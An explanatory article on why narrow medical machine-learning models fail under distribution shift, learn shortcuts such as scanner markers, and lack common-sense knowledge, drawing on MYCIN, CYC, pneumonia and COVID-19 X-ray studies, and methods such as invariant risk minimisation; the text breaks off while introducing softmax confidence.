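# Why narrow machine learning models fail on unfamiliar inputs and lack common-sense knowledge

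## Narrow models, unfamiliar inputs and common-sense knowledge

A narrow machine learning model learns one task, such as detecting pneumonia, from one kind or source of data. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, learns from very broad data and is used for many tasks. A narrow model can score well on cases like those it learned from but fail at a new hospital, on an odd input, or on a case that depends on a fact nobody recorded.

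Narrow programs had this problem before machine learning was common. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, used hand-written rules to advise physicians on antibiotics for meningitis and blood infections. McCarthy (1984) reports in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that when a user entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were up.

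### How a model learns from past cases

Most narrow models are trained by supervised learning. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (2026), a review in the Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine, explains the method using the example of choosing an antibiotic for pneumonia. Developers collect past patients' records. Each record pairs features (age, symptoms, other illnesses) with a label (the antibiotic that worked), and the program looks for a pattern that predicts the label from the features.

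Write x for the features, y for the label and f for the model. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each error, in the simplest case 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model so as to make the average loss over the n training cases as small as possible:

average loss = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The hospital already knows the outcomes for those n patients and wants a low average loss on future patients. The only link between the two groups is the assumption that past and future cases are independent draws from the same probability distribution, P(x, y), called the training distribution. If this assumption holds, testing the model on held-out cases, which the developers keep back from training, gives a good estimate of future performance. If a model errs on 10% of 1,000 held-out cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true error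 rate is about 8% to 12%.

That estimate applies only to P. Suppose two models give identical outputs for every kind of patient the training hospital admits, but opposite outputs for children, whom it never admits. The models have the same training loss and held-out score, so the developers have no evidence for preferring one. Whichever model they deploy will still produce an output for a child. The average loss also does not depend on why a prediction is right, so a model can lower it just as readily by relying on a shortcut as on a symptom of the disease. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection with it elsewhere.

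*Artificial intelligence in medicine* warns that training labels often reflect what clinicians did in the past rather than what was best. If physicians prescribed an antibiotic mostly out of habit, a model trained on their prescriptions learns the habit. Testing on held-out data cannot expose the problem, because the held-out labels record the same habit.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training cases and that of the cases met in use. There are two ways to split the joint distribution of features and labels into factors, and the standard kinds of shift correspond to changes in different factors:

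P(x, y) = P(y | x) × P(x) = P(x | y) × P(y)

In **covariate shift**, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a pneumonia model trained mostly on working-age adults might be used at a hospital where half the patients are over 75. An 80-year-old with a given temperature and oxygen level runs the same risk in either population, but the new hospital sees many more such patients. In principle, the developers can correct for this by weighting each training case by Q(x)/P(x), where Q is the distribution at the new hospital. If over-75s made up 1% of the training cases, each of them must count 50 times. If there are only a few dozen of them, the corrected average rests on very little data, and where P(x) is zero the ratio is undefined. An out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, input is one that the training distribution would produce rarely or never, such as a case from that region. Unfamiliarity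 is a property of a single case rather than a population, so even a hospital with no measurable covariate shift will occasionally see an unfamiliar patient.

In **label shift**, P(y) changes but P(x | y) stays the same. For example, the pneumonia model moves from an emergency department, where 10% of the patients it scores have pneumonia, to a walk-in clinic, where 2% do. Patients with pneumonia look the same in both places, and so do patients without it.

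**Concept shift** is a change in P(y | x). For example, if bacteria in the region become resistant to antibiotic X, a patient whose record would have called for X five years ago now needs a different treatment. Reweighting the old cases does not help, because their labels are out of date. A hospital can also cause concept shift just by adopting a new definition of sepsis.

A move from one hospital to another usually mixes these changes, and distinguishing them is useful mainly because each takes different evidence to detect. Unlabelled records from the new hospital will show that its patients are older, but the hospital needs new labels to detect that the right answer for a given patient has changed, and those may take months to arrive.

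### How to measure performance, and what a change of hospital does to it

Medical models of this kind usually output a score between 0 and 1, and the hospital picks a threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who trigger the alarm, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease who don't trigger it. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so researchers often report a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

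The staff who answer the alarms care more about positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct. It depends on the model and also on how common the disease is. With prevalence π,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × π) / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

Take a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and run it on 1,000 patients at each of the two sites from the label-shift example:

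| | Emergency department (10% have the disease) | Walk-in clinic (2% have the disease) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without the disease | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 80 / 170 = 47% | 16 / 114 = 14% |

Both columns describe the same model, with the same sensitivity, specificity and AUROC. But nearly half of the alarms in the emergency department are for sick patients, compared with one in seven at the clinic. A published AUROC is therefore a poor guide to how many alarms will be false.

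Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients it assigns a 30% risk have the disease. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would ruin the calibration without changing the AUROC. Label shift also ruins calibration, but a clinic that knows its own prevalence can correct for it by multiplying the odds behind each prediction by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old, here (2/98) ÷ (10/90), or about 0.18. A predicted risk of 47% becomes 14%, which matches the table. The correction assumes that P(x | y) stayed fixed, which may not hold if the clinic has a different scanner or milder cases of the disease.

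### Common-sense and background knowledge

The failures described so far come from how often each kind of case occurs. MYCIN's cholera answer has a different cause. Nothing in the program represented the fact that the diarrhoea also needs treatment, which a physician would see at once.

Common-sense knowledge consists of facts about the everyday world that people take for granted and seldom write down. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995), a report on a project that began in 1984 to enter such facts into a computer by hand, gives examples. One is that you have to be awake to eat. Another is that dividing a lump of peanut butter gives two smaller lumps, while sawing a table down the middle does not give two smaller tables. Lenat observed that textbooks, encyclopedias and even children's books are unlikely to state such facts, and that telling them to another person would probably confuse or insult him. This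 matters for any program that learns from records, because the people who write records leave out the same facts for the same reason.

*Enabling Agents to Work Together* (Guha and Lenat, 1994) describes common-sense knowledge as whatever a high school teacher assumes students know before their first class: notions of time, space and cause, a sense of what people can do and what they feel, and enough history and current affairs to follow an allusion. Background knowledge here means common-sense knowledge plus the basic knowledge that any practitioner of a field has. For example, every nurse knows that a patient who is losing fluid needs it replaced.

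In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the 1984 lecture, McCarthy described several kinds of common-sense knowledge and checked MYCIN against them. He considered knowledge of how events change situations the most important. MYCIN's rules mapped the user's answers to a treatment but did not predict its effects, so a hospital could not use the program to estimate when a patient might go home, nor could a physician use it to find out what harm penicillin might cause. Events can also overlap, as when the damaged intestines go on losing fluid while the antibiotic kills the cholera bacteria. McCarthy called a convenient way of expressing such concurrent events "a major unsolved problem of AI". Other kinds of knowledge concern people, such as the fact that a patient may refuse a bad-tasting medicine unless someone convinces him that he needs it. McCarthy thought facts about objects in space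 were probably unimportant to MYCIN, though a robot physician would need everyday physics.

Common sense requires more than knowing facts. *Common Sense Reasoning*, the next part of the lecture, describes how everyday inference differs from ordinary deduction. In deduction, extra premises never cancel a conclusion, but in daily life they constantly do. If you know that a man has a car, you might think of asking him for a ride. You drop the idea when you learn that the car is in for repair, then return to it when you hear that it will be ready in half an hour. Researchers call this nonmonotonic reasoning. Lenat's project encountered the same problem in its facts, nearly all of which turned out to hold only by default. For example, one can usually see people's noses and not their hearts, except during heart surgery. A narrow model with a fixed list of features is poorly suited to this kind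 of revision, because a fact that is not on the list cannot cancel a conclusion.

### Unfamiliar input, missing knowledge, missing modality

Three distinct problems can make a prediction wrong. The input may be unfamiliar, so the training cases give little guidance about it. The model may lack background knowledge that any practitioner would apply, even when the input is ordinary. Or the deciding evidence may be in a modality (a kind of data, such as images, text or tables of measurements) that the model does not take in.

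A single patient can present all of these problems. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* notes that corticosteroids suppress fever, and that a language model without enough examples of infection in patients on steroids might wrongly treat a normal temperature as evidence against pneumonia. The review offers this as a possibility, not a recorded error. A narrow model could fail in a similar way. In a hypothetical case, a 68-year-old woman who takes high doses of a steroid for rheumatoid arthritis comes to hospital with a cough and no fever. The hospital's model uses vital signs and blood results and was trained on general medical patients. It gives her a low risk of pneumonia because most pneumonia in its training data came with a fever.

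Her combination of measurements was rare in those data. The model doesn't represent the effect of steroids on temperature. It also doesn't receive the letter from her rheumatologist that contains the prescription, or the X-ray that shows the new shadow on her lung.

The developers could fix any one of these problems and the model could still be wrong about her. If they add the letters, the model receives the name of the drug, but a handful of steroid patients is too few for it to learn what the name implies about temperature. If they add thousands of steroid patients but leave out the letters, the model learns that pneumonia without fever is more common than it had seemed. It then raises its risk estimate a little for everyone with a normal temperature but cannot single her out. If they add the X-ray, the model might well get the right answer without any knowledge of steroids. Developers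 therefore cannot tell from a wrong prediction alone which of the three problems caused it, and if they guess wrong, they may pay for a lot of data that does not fix the error.

### From written rules to learned models

McCarthy reported that MYCIN, when used as its builders intended, scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and as well as experts in bacterial disease. But it could represent only bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. It could not represent doctors, hospitals, illness or death. The experts he asked disagreed about whether it would be right to sell the program to doctors. Some would have allowed it if someone kept the database current. Others thought the program was nowhere near usable outside experiments because "it doesn't know its own limitations".

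In the discussion after his lecture, McCarthy was more cautious than his title suggests. He said that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense, and that it was not clear whether MYCIN needed any of its own. A questioner proposed that the patient would be safe only if at least two of the three (program, physician and patient) had common sense.

Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha illustrated the problem with a skin-disease program that someone runs on a 1969 Chevrolet. The user reports reddish-brown spots on the body, with no more on the trunk than elsewhere, and the program diagnoses measles. Every answer is true of a rusty car, but the program has no rule that patients are alive. In a companion example, a program approves a car loan for an 18-year-old who claims twenty years in the same job. In an earlier article titled *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) called the general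 fault brittleness, meaning that software breaks down on problems its builders did not foresee. Their remedy was to write down the missing facts, and by 1995 a person-century of work had produced about a million entries.

The field mostly turned to programs that extract their own patterns from past cases. According to *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, a rule-based system handles only the situations that someone programmed, and has to be reprogrammed by hand for each new guideline or resistant strain. A learned model can pick up connections that nobody thought to write down, and developers can update it with new data. With deep learning, which uses large neural networks that work on raw images and text, developers no longer have to choose the features themselves. When they do choose the features, the predictions won't reflect a rare condition that they left out.

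The move from hand-written rules to trained neural networks also removed a modest safeguard. When a user typed in a bacterium outside MYCIN's vocabulary, such as the newly discovered cause of Legionnaires' disease, the program returned "unrecognized response". A neural network for chest X-rays has no such check and computes a score from any grid of numbers of the right size, including a photograph of a rusty car. An engineer could also read through MYCIN's rules and notice that none of them mentioned fluid loss, but can't tell from reading a network's weights that its training data lacked a certain kind of patient.

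McCarthy also pointed to a limit on what a learning program can represent. The learning programs of 1958 could only set numerical parameters, and Arthur Samuel's checkers program could not produce some desirable behaviour under any setting of its parameters. Today's networks have vastly more parameters and a vastly wider range of possible behaviour. But a model that receives only vital signs and blood results cannot distinguish the woman on steroids from a patient with the same numbers and no prescription, however its parameters are set.

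## Why models learn cues that stop working elsewhere

Suppose a hospital X-rays patients with suspected pneumonia, half of whom have it. Each image contains two cues. One is a true finding, a shadow on the lung, which agrees with the label in 80% of cases. The other is a marker that the scanner prints in the corner. Staff send the sickest patients to a portable scanner with its own marker, so the marker agrees with the label in 95% of cases. Once the label is known, neither cue gives any information about the other. For 1,000 patients the counts are:

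| | Patients | Marker is right | Shadow is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues agree | 770 | 760 | 760 |
| Cues disagree | 230 | 190 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 800 |

When the cues agree, it makes no difference which one a model follows. When they disagree, the marker is right for 190 of 230 patients. The predictor with the smallest average error therefore follows the marker in every case and scores 95%. At a second hospital, staff assign patients to scanners at random, so the marker agrees with the label only half the time and the same model scores 50%. A model that used only the shadow would score 80% at both hospitals, but developers who compared the two models on held-out cases from the first hospital would reject the one that used the shadow.

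The same preference is present at each step of training. A logistic model gives each cue a weight, adds up the weighted cues and converts the sum into a probability. Code a cue as +1 if it points to pneumonia and −1 if it points away. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to

average of (label − predicted probability) × cue

where the label is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise. Before training, the model predicts 0.5 for everyone, and the average is 0.45 for the marker and 0.30 for the shadow. The marker's weight grows faster because the marker has a stronger correlation with the label. No term in the formula depends on whether a cue is a sign of disease. The weights settle at about 2.94 for the marker and 1.39 for the shadow, the natural logarithms of the odds (19 to 1 and 4 to 1) that each cue is right. More patients from the same hospital would only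 make these estimates more precise.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules a network can learn by which tests they pass. A rule that only memorises the training cases fails on held-out cases, so developers notice it. A shortcut passes the held-out test but fails on data from elsewhere, while the intended rule passes both.

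In one demonstration, researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers swapped the positions, it classified by location and got the shapes wrong. Shape and location both predicted the correct label for every training picture, so nothing in those pictures indicated that the task was meant to be about shape.

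### Pneumonia X-rays at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether networks that read chest X-rays remain accurate at other hospitals. They collected 158,323 X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept all the Indiana images for testing. The AUROCs were:

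| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The jointly trained network scored 0.931 on the test that mixed patients from the two hospitals, but within either hospital it did about as well as the network trained there alone. The gain appears only on the mixed test, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the pool came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scores 0.861.

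A network can apply such a rule only if it can identify where an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the source, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images.

To isolate the cause, they then assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the network performed about equally well on the pooled test and in Indiana. When one hospital had a rate of 9% and the other 1%, the pooled score rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana.

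The evidence from Indiana is thin, since only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. People labelled the Indiana images and software labelled the rest, which might also account for some of the drop. Pooling the data may not have harmed the model itself, since the jointly trained network had the highest AUROC of the three in Indiana, but it would have been a mistake to expect 0.931 at a new hospital.

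Adding a second hospital to the training data can remove a shortcut or create one. In the scanner marker example, equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals would lower the marker's overall agreement to 72.5%, below the shadow's 80%, so a model that could not tell the hospitals apart would do best to follow the shadow. But a network that recognises the hospital can follow the marker at the first and the shadow at the second. It would still be right 95% of the time at the first hospital, but its training would not determine which cue it should use at a third.

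### COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020, developers of COVID-19 detection models had few positive X-rays. Many took positive images from one collection and negative ones from another, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models to find out what they had learned. Their first dataset combined 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific publications and from websites, with the 112,120 NIH images as negatives. The models did well on held-out images from this dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on a second dataset from Valencia, Spain. Models trained on the Valencia data showed a similar drop when tested on the first dataset, even though the Valencia positives and negatives came from the same region.

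DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop. The performance of simpler models fell as much. The drop also remained when they counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, so different definitions of the disease in the two datasets are less likely to explain it.

They looked for the shortcuts with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges and the letters that radiographers add to mark left and right. Because a map does not prove that a region changes the prediction, the researchers tested this by editing the images. They swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. A letter in the style of the positive collection raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the change was larger than from swapping random patches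 of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top border of the image also raised the odds, because patients in the two collections had posed differently.

Some shortcuts also work at the new hospital. For example, the networks could detect a patient's sex in both datasets. If more men than women tested positive in both places, a model could use sex to score well on external validation while detecting little of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. They partly inferred this from the half of performance lost at the new hospital and from the shortcuts that still work there, and did not measure each cue's share.

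The way people collect images can affect whether a dataset contains shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether a property such as sharpness or contrast can separate positive from negative images. The networks detected both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular open collection that computer scientists had assembled, but neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those three collections may still contain shortcuts that the networks could not detect.

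### Models that tie on the held-out test

In the scanner marker example, the wrong model fits the home data better than the right one. Sometimes two models fit the home data equally well, like the two described earlier whose predictions differ only for children.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. They trained the same image classifier repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. The resulting classifiers had almost the same accuracy on the standard test, but their accuracies varied much more on blurred, pixelated or otherwise degraded images. The researchers found similar variation in medical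 models, including one for diabetic eye disease that they tested on photographs from a type of camera absent from its training data.

Developers who train one model and test it on held-out cases see none of this variation. They could train several models and compare them on a stress test, a set of cases that varies something the held-out set keeps fixed, such as the camera. But the results will help them choose well only if the stress test varies what will change in use.

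### A bound on the error at a new hospital

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, derived a limit on how much worse a model can do on a new distribution. Call the training distribution S (the source) and the new one T (the target). Let H be the set of models that the training procedure could return, and ε the share of cases a model gets wrong. For yes-or-no labels, every model h in H satisfies

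ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The first term, ε_S(h), is the error at home, which held-out cases estimate well.

The second measures how much the inputs differ between the two hospitals in ways that models of this kind can detect. Any two models in H disagree at some rate at the home hospital and at some rate at the new one. Half of d is the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs of models. Estimating d requires no labels, so unlabelled records from the new hospital are enough.

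The last term, λ, is the smallest total of home error and new-hospital error that any single model in H achieves. It is large if no model in H predicts well at both hospitals, which can happen after concept shift. Estimating λ requires labels from the new hospital.

The scanner example, with the shadow at 80% and the marker at 95%, is small enough that we can calculate every term. We assume that half the patients at each hospital have pneumonia.

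| Cues in the input | Model | Home error | ½ d | λ | Bound | True error at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Follows the marker | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Both | Follows the shadow | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Shadow only | Follows the shadow | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Marker only | Follows the marker | 0.05 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The bound holds in every row, but it's a poor guide to which model to use. In the first two rows, it is lower for the model that fails. This happens because d and λ are the same for every model in a fixed H, so the bound can only rank those models by their home error.

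A common remedy is to process the inputs until the two hospitals look alike. In the bottom two rows, removing either the marker or the shadow brings d to zero, because each cue on its own is equally common at both hospitals. Developers without labels from the new hospital would see a perfect match either way but a lower home error with the shadow removed, so they would keep the marker.

The bound doesn't guarantee that reducing d will reduce the error, since λ may grow in the process. Domain adaptation, which uses data from a new distribution to fit a model to it, sometimes increases the error for this reason. *Domain adaptation in small-scale and heterogeneous biological datasets* cites a case in which a network designed to match product photographs to real-world photographs lost 10% of its accuracy on the real-world ones. The bound also applies to one particular target, so it doesn't cover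 a hospital from which the developers have no data.

### Changing the training data or the training objective

Augmentation changes the training data rather than the loss function. Developers add altered copies of the training cases and keep the labels. If they paste a randomly chosen marker onto each X-ray, the marker matches the label only 50% of the time, so the best predictor uses the shadow instead. Developers can do this only if they know that the marker is the problem. Generic augmentation, such as random rotation and colour changes, does not require that knowledge but may leave the shortcut in place.

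Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, built ModelAuditor, a program that uses a large language model to ask developers where they will use an image model, choose realistic alterations such as dimmer lighting, and measure how much performance drops under each. They used it to test a prize-winning melanoma classifier for use with smartphone cameras in rural clinics. Modest changes in brightness cut the share of melanomas the classifier detected from 59% to 47%.

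Four types of network trained to find metastases in tissue slides from four hospitals lost an average of 7% in AUROC when tested at a fifth, which prepared its slides differently. Retraining with augmentations that imitated differences in staining recovered up to 15% of the loss, more than generic augmentation did. That is a gain of at most about 1% in AUROC, so most of the gap remained even though the augmentation addressed a known cause.

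**Invariant risk minimisation** changes the training objective instead. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), reasoning that a real sign of disease should predict the label equally well at every hospital, whereas a shortcut's reliability should vary. Suppose the marker agrees with the label 95% of the time at one training hospital and 85% at another, and the shadow agrees 80% of the time at both. Ordinary training on the pooled cases still produces a model that relies on the marker, which agrees with the label 90% of the time overall. But a model that gives the marker's answer a 90% probability is underconfident at the first hospital and overconfident at the second, whereas an 80% probability for the shadow's answer is correct at both.

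The method penalises this mismatch. In the form that Fokoué (2026) gives in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, with the penalty's weight written here as μ, training minimises the sum over hospitals e of

R^e(h) + μ × (slope of R^e(w · h) at w = 1)²

R^e(h) is the average loss at hospital e, and w is a number that multiplies the model's output. If the outputs at some hospital are too close to zero or too far from it, changing w slightly would lower the loss there. The slope of the loss with respect to w is then not zero, and training penalizes the model.

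Arjovsky and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits whose colour, in the training data, predicted the label better than their shape did. The colour matched the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training sets but only 10% of the time in the test set. A model trained the ordinary way scored about 17% on the test set, while one trained with their method scored about 67%, not far below the 75% that a model could get by classifying every shape correctly.

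Fokoué argues that the method recovers the causal features if the training environments are diverse enough, but that condition is hard to meet. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) found that, in a simple linear model, the method can still rely on shortcuts unless there are more training environments than independent shortcut features. Two hospitals may well differ in scanner, patient position, image border and lettering, and few developers have data from dozens of hospitals.

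A related approach is to train directly for **invariance across hospitals**. Developers attach a second network that is trained to predict the hospital from the main model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which the model turns each patient's record. They train the main model to predict the outcome while making the second network fail. If the hospital can't be recovered from the representation, the model can't use it as a shortcut.

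Removing all information about the hospital from a model's representation works poorly when the disease is much more common at one hospital. Information about who has pneumonia then also indicates where they are, so removing the hospital information also removes some of the information useful for diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues ruled out such methods for the COVID-19 collections, where every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another.

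### Do the special methods beat ordinary training?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on invariant risk minimisation, published the best-known objection to such methods, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, in 2020. They pointed out that researchers had compared their methods using different networks, augmentations and amounts of tuning. They reran the leading methods on seven image datasets under the same conditions. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the others on average, and no method beat it by more than one percentage point.

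They also argued that a method is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings. Most methods have settings, such as μ above. Choosing them on cases from the new hospital uses information that a developer wouldn't have, and choosing them on home cases can favour the shortcut again.

A result from March 2026 appears to contradict them. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, combined the hospital-guessing network with a penalty for needing different predictors at different hospitals. They report training on records from three hospital systems to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and deterioration within 48 hours, and then testing at a fourth:

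| | Ordinary training | Invariant training |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC at the training hospitals | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| AUROC at the held-out hospital | 0.819 | 0.842 |
| Accuracy in guessing the hospital from the representation | 72.1% | 39.7% |

The gain at the held-out hospital is 2.3 points, about half of the 4.6 points that ordinary training lost there. Each component contributed to the gain. The AUROC was 0.831 without the hospital-guessing network and 0.834 without the penalty.

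But the paper does not name the four hospital systems, state the number of patients or identify a dataset. It says the records were collected from hospitals, but readers cannot confirm whether they are real or simulated. It also gives no confidence intervals, and an AUROC difference of 0.023 could be noise in a small test set. It does not explain how Zhang and Li chose the strengths of the two penalties, an omission Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had complained about. The result is weak evidence against their objection until someone repeats it on a named dataset.

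Kuhn and Buettner's result for tissue slides is better documented, since they used a public dataset and four types of network. The result is consistent with the objection, because augmentation is ordinary training on altered data.

Zhang and Li's method assumes that a hospital's habits, such as which tests staff order and when, affect the record but have no bearing on the outcome once the patient's physical state is known, so a model should discard them. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*. They argue that staff order tests because they are worried about a patient, so the pattern of tests also contains information about how ill the patient is. They trained models on intensive-care patients admitted on weekdays and tested them on patients admitted at weekends, when testing patterns differ. The models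 that ignored the timing and choice of laboratory tests did worse after the shift than a model that learned to predict both alongside survival. However, the patients came from a single public database, and a move from weekdays to weekends is milder than a move between hospitals.

### Looking for shortcuts before training

Most of these remedies work better if developers know which cue to worry about. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool that ranks possible shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains the diagnostic model. G-AUDIT extends an earlier method for medical images, *Data AUDIT* (2023), to text and tables.

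The tool starts from the attributes recorded alongside each case, such as age, clinic or image size, and calculates two numbers for each. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y,

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

where H measures uncertainty. This is how much uncertainty about the label disappears once the attribute is known. Detectability measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the image or text itself. To estimate it, the tool trains a separate network to predict the attribute and checks it on held-out cases. If the disease affects the image, that network might guess the attribute just by recognising the disease, so the tool trains one network on patients who have it and another on those who don't. An attribute is a risk if both numbers are high, because a model can then read it and gain from it.

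Drenkow and colleagues ran the tool on 25,331 images of skin lesions. These are some of its results for telling malignant from benign lesions:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image height has no medical meaning, but it can identify the camera or the clinic. The original height remained detectable even after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions. To translate the utilities into a change in AUROC, they planted an artificial cue with the same utility in the images, trained a model, and tested it on images in which the cue pointed to the wrong answer. AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since real shortcuts seldom reverse completely and are rarely as easy to detect as a planted one.

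In a table of 34,386 intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as a missing temperature reading. In a set of clinical notes, the medical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex for two of three tasks. Drenkow and colleagues caution that this doesn't rule out unequal performance between groups, because specialty is linked to both race and sex. For example, all the obstetrics patients were female.

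The tool can only examine attributes that someone recorded, so it would miss the scanner marker if the dataset had no column for it. It also cannot distinguish a shortcut from a symptom. In the example at the start of this section, the marker has a mutual information of 0.71 bits with the label and the shadow has 0.28 bits, and a network can easily detect both. The tool would flag both, with the marker first, and a radiologist would have to point out that only the shadow is a sign of pneumonia.

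### Benchmark scores and transfer

A benchmark is a fixed dataset on which researchers compare models. In the PLOS Biology opinion article *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) object to using benchmark scores as evidence that a model will work elsewhere. This use assumes that the benchmark varies in the same ways as the cases the model meets in use. For a task such as spotting an animal in photographs from an automatic camera, the distance, angle, background and other species present can combine in too many ways for any test set to cover.

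They cite a network trained on more than 3 million such photographs from 18 studies across the United States. It was about 97% accurate on images from its training domain, but despite the breadth of its training data, its accuracy fell as low as about 36% on other datasets from the same region. They also cite work on bird flocks in which the models with the best benchmark scores were not the most accurate when researchers checked the results by hand.

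They conclude that most, if not all, current measures of transferability are severely misleading outside tightly constrained tasks. The article presents no new data, and a few striking failures can't establish how common such failures are. The scanner example and the 0.931 that Zech and colleagues obtained do establish the more modest claim that a benchmark score alone isn't enough to predict the accuracy a user will get.

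O'Shea-Wheller and Murray recommend that researchers publish their test images and state the conditions under which they expect a score to hold. They also want researchers to link to online tools that let users run a model on their own labelled data, since they think only data from the intended place of use can show how well the model will do there. A hospital would therefore need to label some of its own cases before relying on a model. This test would expose the model's reliance on the scanner marker at the second hospital, but at the first hospital the model would keep scoring 95% until the hospital changed how it assigns patients to scanners.

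A local result can also go out of date or depend on which local patients the developers used. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a COVID-19 X-ray model had an AUROC of 0.76 on data collected from one institution's patients up to February 2021. Its AUROC was 0.67 on a second set of 5,893 patients from the same institution, with data collected up to January 2022.

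## Why models are confident on unfamiliar inputs, and how such inputs can be detected

A hospital can measure a model's average accuracy on its own patients by labelling some of their cases. That average does not show whether the model can handle a particular patient, such as one with a metal implant or one whose temperature a nurse mistyped. A drop in confidence would warn staff about such patients, but models often stay highly confident on unfamiliar inputs.

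### How scores become probabilities

A neural network that classifies inputs computes one score, f_k(x), for each of its K classes. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

p_k(x) = e^(f_k(x)) / [e^(f_1(x)) + … + e^(f_K(x))]

The probabilities always add up to 1, and the formula assigns no probability to "none of these". A network whose only classes are bacterial and viral pneumonia must divide all the probability between them, even if the image shows a car.

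With two classes, only the gap between the scores, g = f_1 − f_2, matters:

p_1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

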